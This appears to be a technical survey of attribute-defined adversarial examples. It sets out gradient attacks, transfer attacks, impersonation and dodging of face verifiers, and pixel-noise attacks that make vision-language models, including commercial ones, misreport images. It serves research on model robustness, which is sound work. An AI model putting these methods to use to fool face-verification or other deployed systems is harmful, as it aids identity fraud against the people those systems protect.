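# Adversarial examples defined by a visual attribute instead of a pixel budget

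## Adversarial examples and the limits of pixel budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. In the usual illustration, the attacker changes the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier labels it as some other animal. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a "hardly perceptible" change could make a deep neural network misclassify an image.

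Most research since then has kept the change small with a pixel budget, which limits how far the altered image's pixel values may differ from the original's. A smaller line of work, which began in 2018, instead limits the attacker to a visual change that people can name, such as a new hair colour, added eyeglasses or fog. The pixel values may change as much as that requires.

### Classifiers and face verifiers

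To a computer, a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels is a list of 37,632 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier turns this list into a score for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes F(x) for the list of scores for an image x. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest score. An attack succeeds when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

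A face verifier decides whether two photographs show the same person. It must work for people who were not in its training data, so it can't rely on a fixed list of classes. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network to turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in their case) that works as a position in space. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people farther apart. The verifier accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold.

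The operator sets the threshold d by choosing a tolerable false positive rate (also called the false accept rate), which is the share of all pairs of different people that are at a distance of d or less. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends 0.1% for automated border control, according to *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019). For one of the verifiers that *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked with edits to facial attributes, a rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of 1.244, and a rate of 0.01% gives 0.597. An attacker trying to pass as another person must therefore get about twice as close under the stricter setting.

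A threshold is also valid only for the kind of image it was calibrated on. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how thirteen methods for hiding faces from recognition software had been evaluated. Ten of the evaluations used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and have a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The thresholds come close to that rate on faces that have been aligned and cropped, as they are in deployed systems. On whole photographs, which several of the evaluations used, they wrongly match 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people, because shared backgrounds and framing make the embeddings more alike. Thresholds that are too loose inflate the success rate of attacks that impersonate someone else. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two makeup-based attacks with corrected thresholds, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and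 from 31.6% to 14.7%.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "school bus" for the image of the panda. This report calls that particular answer the output target. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest and one picked at random. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

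For face verifiers, the corresponding terms are dodging, where the altered photograph no longer matches its own subject, and impersonation, where it matches another chosen person. Impersonation can succeed without dodging, because a verifier compares one pair at a time and can match the altered photograph to both people. A classifier returns only one label, so an image that receives the target label has necessarily lost the correct one.

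Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. One way around this limit is to use transfer, where an image made to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could fool a second network trained on different data. The attacker can therefore train or download a substitute model, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting image to the real system.

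Adversarial images that fool one model often fail to fool another. Qiu and colleagues ran a standard pixel-level impersonation attack against one face verifier and tested the images on a closely related one. When the attack aimed for the one-in-a-thousand threshold, 3.2% of the images also fooled the second verifier at that threshold. When it aimed for the stricter one-in-ten-thousand threshold, 53% did. Images that barely cross the threshold on one model tend to miss it on another, so a transfer rate means little unless the thresholds are also reported.

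### How a pixel budget works

Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original, a list with one entry per pixel value. A norm boils that list down to a single size. Two norms matter most for images:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every value in the image, but none by more than the limit.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖2 = √(Σ δᵢ²). It can stay small when many values change slightly, or when a few change a lot.

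Both are ℓp norms. A pixel budget caps one of them at ε, and this cap determines the allowed set, meaning all the images the attacker may submit for a given original. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers built around a few fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

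With white-box access, finding an image inside the budget is a matter of calculus. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the model moves towards the output target t, and computes its gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest method takes one step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ loss(x, t))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that helps the attack, which uses the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. The main defence, adversarial training, runs such an attack during training and teaches the model to label the resulting images correctly.

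After more than a decade of work, defences against even these small changes are only partly effective. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust model labels 75.28% of test images correctly under a standard set of four attacks. On unaltered images it scores 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. The average accuracy under attack across the 98 models is 53.44%. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, since a fifth attack might succeed on images where these four fail.

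### A change of hair colour

A portrait of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face verifiers, has 37,632 colour values, three per pixel. If recolouring the hair changes a tenth of them, about 3,763, by 100 levels out of 255 each, the ℓ∞ size of the change is the largest single change, 100/255, or about 0.39. The ℓ2 size is the square root of 3,763 × 0.392², or about 24.1.

The common budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031. Changing every value in the picture by that full amount gives an ℓ2 size of √37,632 × 0.0314, or about 6.1. The recoloured portrait is more than twelve times over the limit in ℓ∞, and in ℓ2 it is about four times as far from the original as any image within the budget can be. Yet it can look like an ordinary picture of the same person with a new hair colour.

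Raising the budget does not solve the problem, because a norm measures only how much an image has changed, not what has changed in it. A limit of 100/255 would allow the new hair, but it would also allow every other image in which no pixel value changes by more than 100 levels, including some so noisy that nobody could recognise the face.

An altered image can also stay within the pixel budget and still be easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs identify the altered images almost perfectly. This evidence is about detection by software, not by people.

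Researchers who used the norms already knew about these limits. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient". Researchers kept using the budget because it is precise, easy to search within and the same for everyone. A small enough budget also ensures label preservation, the condition that people give the altered image the same label as the original, so nobody has to be asked whether the altered picture still shows a panda. Without the budget, an attacker loses that assurance.

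### Models that generate images

Nearly every possible list of 37,632 numbers is meaningless static, so an attacker without a pixel budget needs another way to keep the image believable. Many of the attacks use a generative model, a network trained to produce images.

Several kinds of generative model have an encoder, which turns an image into an internal code, usually a more compact one, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The space of all such codes is called the latent space. Neighbouring codes tend to give similar images, so a small move in latent space can change thousands of pixel values together in a way that makes visual sense, such as lightening the hair or opening the mouth.

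A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. ("Adversarial" here refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples.) A conditional GAN also takes an instruction, such as a class label. One that takes a photograph and a list of attributes as well can work as an attribute editor. Given a portrait with black hair and the instruction "blonde", it should return the same portrait with blonde hair, but in practice the rest of the picture changes slightly too. The editor that Qiu and colleagues used does not reproduce its input exactly even when the attributes stay the same, so they added a step to reduce that error.

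Diffusion models, the newer type, learn to remove noise. Training adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, often guided by a text prompt. One common way to edit a photograph is to partly cover it with noise and then remove the noise using a different prompt. Many diffusion models apply these steps to codes produced by an encoder, and a decoder turns the resulting codes into the final image.

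### Leaving the pixel budget in 2018

Three papers in 2018 dropped the norm, each going further than the one before. In April, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the colours of whole images, requiring only that a person see the same object before and after. The accuracy of a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a network adversarially trained against pixel-budget attacks fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, objected that people can easily tell the recoloured images from normal photographs.

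The following month, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the need for an original photograph. Let o(x) be the label that people give an image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people and for which o(x) ≠ f(x). Pixel-budget adversarial examples are a special case in which the image must also lie within ε of a correctly classified test image.

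To find such images, they trained a conditional GAN on, for example, handwritten digits. They had it generate 3s and searched its latent space for a code whose image the classifier would label as a different digit. The search objective also included a term that kept the code near a random starting point, so that the results would vary, and a term that used a separate classifier to keep the image a 3. Five paid workers then labelled each image, and the majority vote determined its label.

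Song and colleagues tried this on two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget can alter the answer for most images. For the stronger of the two, the proof guaranteed that any attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would have a success rate of at most 5.8%. The classifier misclassified all of the generated images by construction, and people assigned 88.8% of them to the intended digit. The proof remained valid, they pointed out, because it did not cover images of this kind. Without a pixel budget, however, a generated image may not clearly show the intended digit. Workers' votes confirmed only 57.3% of the images intended as 1s.

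In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a public contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that replaced the norm limit with human judgement. Attackers could submit any image that every judge called unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would get its full code. To stop models from avoiding mistakes by always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a set of clean images. A single confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win the large prize.

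## What makes an attack attribute-defined

Attribute-defined attacks are more restricted than those in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where attackers could take their images from anywhere. The attacker must start from a particular photograph and may change only the named attribute.

### The conditions

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the permitted images with an attribute editor G. It takes an original image x and a list of numbers a, one for each adjustable attribute, and returns the edited image G(x, a). One number might control facial hair, with zero or a negative value for none and a positive value for some. If A contains all the settings that the attacker may use, the allowed set is

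{ G(x, a) : a ∈ A }

An attacker with five adjustable attributes has five numbers to choose. With a pixel budget and a small portrait, there are 37,632.

Being in this set is not enough. Write x′ for the edited image; o is again the label that people give, and f the model's answer. An attribute-defined adversarial example also has to meet four conditions:

- The edit works. If the attacker asked for eyeglasses, people can see eyeglasses.
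- The rest of the picture stays as it was.
- People keep the label: o(x′) = o(x).
- The model gives a wrong answer: f(x′) ≠ o(x′). If the attacker has an output target t, then f(x′) = t.

Image editors often change more than the intended attribute. The prompts in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) are written to make an image model change one attribute and preserve identity, pose and background, but a prompt can't guarantee that result. Joshi and colleagues concede that nobody can separate attributes perfectly in practice. *StyleAT* (2026) gives an example from face recognition, where it analyzes the main ways an attack called BoundStyle alters faces. The leading one makes people look older, with thinner hair and more beard. The next changes the lighting and the shape of the nose together, so an attacker couldn't use it to change only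 the lighting.

The expertise needed to judge whether an attack changed an image's true label depends on the task. A chest X-ray requires a clinician, though anyone can label a panda. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), clinicians therefore examined whether successful attacks also changed the human diagnosis.

### Three published definitions

Joshi and colleagues define an attack as turning x into x̃ = G(x, a) so that f(x̃) ≠ f(x). They want the editor G to reproduce the parts of the image that are meant to stay fixed, and to adjust each attribute independently while disturbing those parts as little as possible. The paper's introduction describes the images as natural and acceptable to a human observer, but the formula does not include human judgment. An edit that turned a woman's portrait into a man's would satisfy the formula if a gender classifier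 changed its answer, even though the new answer would be right. An edit that corrected the model's earlier mistake would also satisfy it, because the formula compares the model's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer.

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) adds a stricter, "universal" version, in which the same change to one factor in latent space must fool the classifier on many images with the same label, at a rate above a set threshold.

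Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, build their definition around human judgement. They assume that the original has exactly one correct label and that the model gets it right. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by resubmitting an image that the model already misread, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another. The altered image then has to meet three conditions:

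- Semantic preservation: annotators most often give it the same label that they most often give the original.
- Attack success: the model gives a different label from that one.
- Δ-imperceptibility: when people rate how modified images look, the average ratings of altered and original images differ by at most Δ. Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2.

This definition covers any change that an ℓp limit on pixels does not describe, such as repainting a wall or changing a person's hair. It excludes images generated from scratch, such as the digits of Song and colleagues, because they have no original. Despite its name, Δ-imperceptibility allows visible changes. It concerns whether an image looks modified when viewed on its own, so a face with added glasses can pass if it looks as unedited as the real photographs do. The standard is the collection that the originals came from, so an altered ImageNet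 picture may be as grainy and badly lit as other ImageNet pictures. Because the condition compares averages, a few obviously edited images could pass if the others look real enough.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, do without an original image. The attacker starts from a text, and the task is to

find x ∈ S(Text) such that M(x) ∈ A_Text

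Here S(Text) is the set of images that match the text, M is the model, and A_Text is the set of answers that conflict with the text. Neither set has a precise boundary. If the text is "great white shark" and the model answers "tiger shark", the answer is wrong, but it is only a minor error. Hu and colleagues therefore use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, to choose a broader category for each label. An attack on a picture of a canoe then succeeds only if the model's answer is not a boat. In one series of tests, their attack's average success rate was 62.0% with the original labels and 47.9% with the broader ones.

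Attacks that start from text need evidence that the image still matches the text, so their generator has to supply a second, similar image that the classifier labels correctly. This evidence is indirect, because no person checks the attacking image and two similar images can have different correct labels. Without an original photograph, there is no rest of the picture to preserve, so an attack that starts from text is attribute-defined only when the text describes a change to a given photograph.

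### Two meanings of "targeted"

The attacker can choose which visual change to make, which wrong answer to cause, both or neither. The usual term "targeted" refers only to the choice of answer. The table separates the two choices.

| | Any wrong answer will do | The attacker chooses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker names the visual change (attribute target) | Joshi and colleagues add eyeglasses until a classifier changes its answer | Qiu and colleagues edit one attribute, such as hair colour, until a verifier matches a chosen person |
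| The attacker names no visual change | Song and colleagues generate 3s that a classifier labels as some other digit | Carlini and Wagner change pixels until a classifier gives a chosen class |

With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. If a gender classifier can answer only "female" or "male", an attacker who wants any wrong answer for a portrait of a woman can get only "male". The main experiments in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, by Joshi and colleagues, use two classes. Qiu and colleagues point this out when contrasting those experiments with their own attack, which can target any identity. An appendix to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* extends the method to road scenes with more than two classes, where an untargeted attack does not specify which wrong answer the classifier should give.

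For a face verifier, the output target is the person to impersonate, as in *Adv-TGD* (2026), which uses text-guided diffusion. The way researchers count successes can also loosen the attribute target. Qiu and colleagues make 17 edited versions of each portrait, one per attribute, and by one of their measures, an attempt to impersonate a chosen person succeeds if any of the 17 fools the verifier.

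### Related attacks and explanations

Many unrestricted attacks don't target a particular attribute. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several that steer a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong, whatever those images look like. It also describes an attack by Dai and colleagues that adjusts several attributes in the model's latent space, which is much closer to an attribute-defined attack. The texture attack of Bhattad and colleagues falls between these two kinds because it changes a specific attribute, but the change is often invisible even though it is large in ℓp terms.

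Counterfactual explanations come from nearly the same calculation as adversarial examples. Such an explanation tells a person what would have led a model to a different decision: with €5,000 more salary and one loan fewer, the bank's program would have accepted the application. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the common problem as finding the x′ that minimises

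d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

The first term measures the distance from the original, the second measures how far the model's answer is from the desired answer y, and λ sets the balance between them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two coincide.

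Freiesleben replies by imagining a classifier that never makes a mistake. Starting from a 3, the search can still find a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly labels 9. It can't find an adversarial example because there are no errors to find. Unlike a counterfactual, then, an adversarial example must be misclassified. The argument is convincing, and it also applies to attributes. Suppose an editor turns black hair blonde. If a hair-colour classifier labels the edited image "blonde", the label is correct and the image is a counterfactual. If a face verifier rejects the same image as a different person, the image is an adversarial example.

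Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, while an attack may change more than it needs to. In the loan case, an example that also changed the applicant's gender would make gender look like a reason for the refusal even if it had not affected the decision. An attribute edit that changes more than necessary can mislead in the same way. The two fields overlap in practice. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) uses attribute-specific adversarial examples to reduce bias in vision models.

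Other attacks use pixel noise to change what a model identifies in an image. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attack vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, they alter a photograph of a dog by at most 4/255 per pixel value so that the model identifies it as a cat. The attack requires full access to the model, and moves the model's internal representation of each part of the photograph towards that of the same part of a cat picture. An attempt succeeds only if the model's answers name the target as the main object, confirm that it is present and deny that the original object is there. The success rate was 38.2% on images at 4/255 and 35.9% on videos at 1/255, a single brightness level. At 4/255, the model confirmed the target's presence in 80.6% of cases, so many of its answers mixed the two pictures.

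*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lets the attacker specify the target meaning with a picture or a text, and also limits the noise in ℓ∞. It reports success rates of up to 97% across three commercial models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Although the goal in both papers may be called "semantic", the target describes what the model should report and doesn't specify a visual attribute to change. A person looking at an altered photograph of a dog should still see a dog, with no new attribute.

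### Whether the label survives

Joshi and colleagues show a portrait of a woman that a gender classifier labels "male" after an image-editing model adds eyeglasses. Glasses do not change anyone's sex, so the classifier is wrong if nothing else in the portrait changed. But if the model learned from photographs in which more men than women wear glasses, it might also have made the face slightly more masculine. Only asking people about the edited portrait could settle this, and Fazlija and colleagues list the paper by Joshi and colleagues among those that did not evaluate image quality at all.

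A moustache is a harder case, because people use facial hair to judge sex. Joshi and colleagues include it in sets of attributes that their attack may change together. If most people take the edited portrait for a man, a classifier's output of "male" matches their judgment. One could object that the woman in the photograph is still a woman. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) draws the causal distinction behind this objection, between a model's prediction, which is always an effect of the image, and the true property, which may be a cause of it. Painting a moustache on the picture does not change the woman's sex, but the classifier and the annotators have only the picture. The moustache counts as a successful attack under the formula of Joshi and colleagues but not under the definition of Fazlija and colleagues.

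An attacker might paint stripes on a horse. *Preserve or Modify?* (2024) lists other features that distinguish a zebra, including a stockier build, larger and rounder ears, an upright, bristly mane and a tufted tail. Someone who knows horses would see a striped horse, but a hurried annotator might click "zebra". An ImageNet classifier might well do the same, since Bhattad and colleagues found that changes in texture alone can fool such models. Whether that is an error depends on how much agreement among annotators a label requires. If 51 of 100 annotators say "horse", the image keeps that label under the definition of Fazlija and colleagues, which uses the most common answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) required 70% agreement, so the image would have no label. It would not qualify for the contest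 of Brown and colleagues, which required every judge to agree.

For an identity verifier, the label is the person. People stay the same person as they age, so a good verifier should tolerate some ageing. But an edited portrait shows only a guess at an older face, and the guess might fit somebody else equally well. If people can't match it to the original, a rejection by the verifier is not clearly a mistake. BoundStyle's changes to the nose and the width of the face are more doubtful, because people recognise one another by such features. Qiu and colleagues call their 17 attributes "identity-preserving" because they mainly concern expression and hair colour. Their human study asked which images looked reasonable, but did not ask whether they showed the same person. Impersonation also requires checking that the edited face doesn't look to people like the person it impersonates, because if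 it does, the verifier makes no error by accepting it.

Qiu and colleagues also inserted a car beside a pedestrian in a street scene, and a model that labels every pixel then failed to identify the pedestrian. For this kind of model, whether the edit preserves the correct label has to be judged separately for each region. Pixels that now show the car should get a new label, and pixels that still show the pedestrian should keep theirs. The missing pedestrian is a real error as long as the car does not hide them.

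### When the true label changes and the answer does not

An edit can also cause the opposite error, in which people see something new but the model's answer stays the same. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) propose this attack in *Adversarial Attack Type I*. If f is the model's label, o is the label people would give, and x′ is the edited version of image x, the ordinary attack has f(x′) ≠ f(x) while o(x′) = o(x), and theirs has f(x′) = f(x) while o(x′) ≠ o(x). Working in latent space, they turned a 3 into an 8 that a classifier with 98.64% test accuracy still labelled 3.

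They trace the ordinary attack to a model's reliance on features people ignore, and the reverse attack to its ignoring features people rely on. To illustrate the reverse attack, they trained a small network to tell points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one, in 100 dimensions. It misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random test points, but it could use only 90 of the dimensions. By changing the other ten, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the network's answer.

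Tramèr and colleagues showed that defences against pixel-budget attacks can make this failure more common. They worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each original, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the difference to alter the original within a budget. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

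With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. A classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change within that budget gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when people give the changed image a new one.

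Less formal defences had the same problem. On the program's images that changed people's labels at this budget, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while a defended one with 60% accuracy against ordinary attacks of the same size agreed 8% of the time. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended classifier.

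A pixel budget forces a trade-off because a norm ranks changes only by size. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people label an image differently. Some changes that don't affect the label, such as new hair colour, can be larger than ε*. A defence that covers only changes up to ε* leaves the model vulnerable to those larger changes, but one that covers more makes the model keep its answer for some images whose true label has changed.

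Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The result holds for any distance between images, including one based on how much an attribute has changed.

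## How an attribute is specified and its change measured

An attribute has to be specified precisely enough to measure, or researchers can't check whether an edit changed it as intended and left the rest of the picture alone. They specify attributes in several ways, from a yes-or-no label to a written instruction.

### Ways to state an attribute

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Eyeglasses" and "Blond_Hair". Many attribute editors were trained on these labels. The labels don't record degree, so thin frames and large sunglasses count the same, and people often disagree about the right answer. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), annotators marked the 40 attributes independently and reached 95% consistency on only 12. On three attributes, they reached 50%, the level of random guessing. Even for the 12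 consistent attributes, the error rate in CelebA's labels was as high as 40% for some values. A model trained on the labels can learn these errors.

A numerical setting adds degree. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, state an attribute as a range S and use an encoder e to read its value from an image. The requirement on a model f is then

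F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every image x with e(x) ∈ S

In one example, e(x) is the angle of a face and S contains all angles below 30° to either side. The model's output f(x) is positive if it detects no eyeglasses, and zero or negative if it detects some. F is −f(x) · f(x₀), where x₀ is the same face seen from the front. F is at or below zero when the two outputs have the same sign, so requiring F ≤ 0 means that turning the head within this range must not change the answer. In practice, one dimension of a generative model's latent space replaces the angle, and the range is in that model's units instead of degrees.

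An attribute can also be a direction in latent space. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, turn an image into a code z and edit it with

z′ = z + δv

where v is a direction of length 1 and δ is the distance to move. A decoder turns z′ back into a picture. If the training images have attribute labels, a short calculation finds the directions that match the labels best. Without labels, one can take the directions in which the codes vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each code as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Directions found without labels have no names, and names assigned by software can mislead. In one public dictionary, the direction named "bin" turned out to change the body of a railway car. The one named "tracks" produced a central view down a receding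 track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

Unlike the other forms, a layout map specifies location. It assigns every pixel a category such as road, car or pedestrian, and a generative model produces an image from it. Qiu and colleagues inserted a car beside a pedestrian by marking a car-shaped area on the map. This fixes the car's position and outline but not its colour or model.

An example image can specify an attribute that is hard to describe in words, such as an exact shade or the weave of a fabric. Bhattad and colleagues took textures from other images this way. But an image has many properties, and the editing method determines which ones carry over to the edited image.

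Text instructions need no labelled photographs and can describe almost anything, but their effect depends heavily on wording. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) examined a text-driven editor from 2023 that needs a description of the original photograph and an edited version of that description. With one description of a photograph, "aged" made the face older but "old" did not, and with another description of the same photograph, the reverse happened. In another case, "old" added glasses with one description but not with the other. These are a few examples judged by eye, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

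Words are also poor at setting amounts. The same editor could not gradually enlarge the fluid-filled ventricles in a brain scan, even when the experimenters varied how strongly the text influenced the picture. *Causal-Adapter* proposes feeding in the number directly, by learning a code c for the attribute and adding a term g(y) that depends on the desired value y.

### Measuring the change

Let x be the original image and x′ the edited one. The most common check uses an attribute classifier h, which gives each attribute k a score from 0 to 1. The change is

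Δₖ = hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)

If the score for eyeglasses rises from 0.02 to 0.97, the edit probably worked. The scores for all other attributes should barely move. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) turns this into a count of how many of CelebA's 40 attributes flip, averaged over N pairs of images:

(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ 1[ĥₖ(xₙ) ≠ ĥₖ(x′ₙ)]

Here ĥₖ is the classifier's yes-or-no answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect edit of one attribute scores 1, but the count is sensitive to small classifier errors. If each of the other 39 answers flips by accident in 2% of pairs, the average count rises by about 0.8.

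For attributes without a trained classifier, researchers can compare the image with a text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, gives images and matching captions similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The gain from the edit is cos(E(x′), T(t)) − cos(E(x), T(t)), where E is the image encoder, T is the text encoder and t describes the desired result. This measure works for any attribute that a caption can describe, but it can also rise because some other part of the image has come to match the text better.

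In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compare text with text instead. They generated and edited aerial pictures to find weaknesses in vehicle detectors. A multimodal model first describes an attribute of the picture, such as its weather, in free text. A program then uses cosine similarity to find the closest value on a predefined list. If no value is close enough, the model's wording becomes a new one.

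The same cosine measures whether a face still belongs to the same person. If φ is a face-recognition network, identity similarity is cos(φ(x), φ(x′)).

None of these scores shows where in the picture the change happened. For that, one needs a mask M, the set of pixels where the change belongs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, calculate the average change outside it:

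D = (1/|M̄|) Σ |xₚ − x′ₚ|, summed over all pixels p outside M

|M̄| is the number of those pixels, and summing over M instead gives the change inside. On 600 edits, FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor that follows written instructions, had an average of 0.204 outside the mask. Further training aimed at avoiding unintended changes lowered it to 0.187, a reduction of 8.4%.

*Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses the share of outside pixels that change by less than a small threshold τ:

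UR = (1/|M̄|) Σ 1[|xₚ − x′ₚ| < τ]

The two measures can disagree. Suppose one edit changes every background pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another turns 2% of them from black to white. The average change is 0.02 in both cases. With a threshold of 0.05, the unchanged share is 100% for the first edit and 98% for the second. Neither measure is much use for fog or a change of season, which should alter the whole picture and leave no unedited area to compare.

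### Explanation-driven counterfactual testing

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks to test whether vision-language models use the evidence they cite. The vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer, and a language model extracts the visual features mentioned in the explanation. An image editor, either FLUX.2 or Gemini Image, then changes one of those features, and the vision-language model answers again.

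The instructions to the editor have a fixed form that lists what to keep, what to change, how to blend it in and what to avoid. Since editors don't always comply, a program checks each edit before it counts:

1. A language model reads the instruction and identifies the target object and the type of edit.
2. A detector looks for the object. If the edit added the object, the detector searches the edited picture, and otherwise the original.
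3. A segmentation model, SAM 2, traces the object's outline. The program widens it slightly to get the mask M.
4. The program aligns the two pictures, so that a small shift of the whole scene does not count as a change everywhere.
5. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour and local contrast differ enough, or if the structure of the surrounding patch does.
6. It calculates the share of changed pixels inside the mask, r_in, and outside it, r_out. The edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%.

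Each failed edit gets one retry, which succeeds about 20% of the time, and edits that fail again are discarded. Two people also judged 128 edits. The program's judgments matched one person's on 89.8% of them and the other's on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%.

The thresholds are loose. If the target covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass when the changed pixels inside the mask make up just over 1% of the picture and those outside it make up almost 27%. The program also checks only where pixels changed, so an edit can pass even if the editor paints a melon when told to replace a rugby ball with a football. The agreement with people suggests that such cases are rare with current editors, but an attacker trying to pass the test would look for them.

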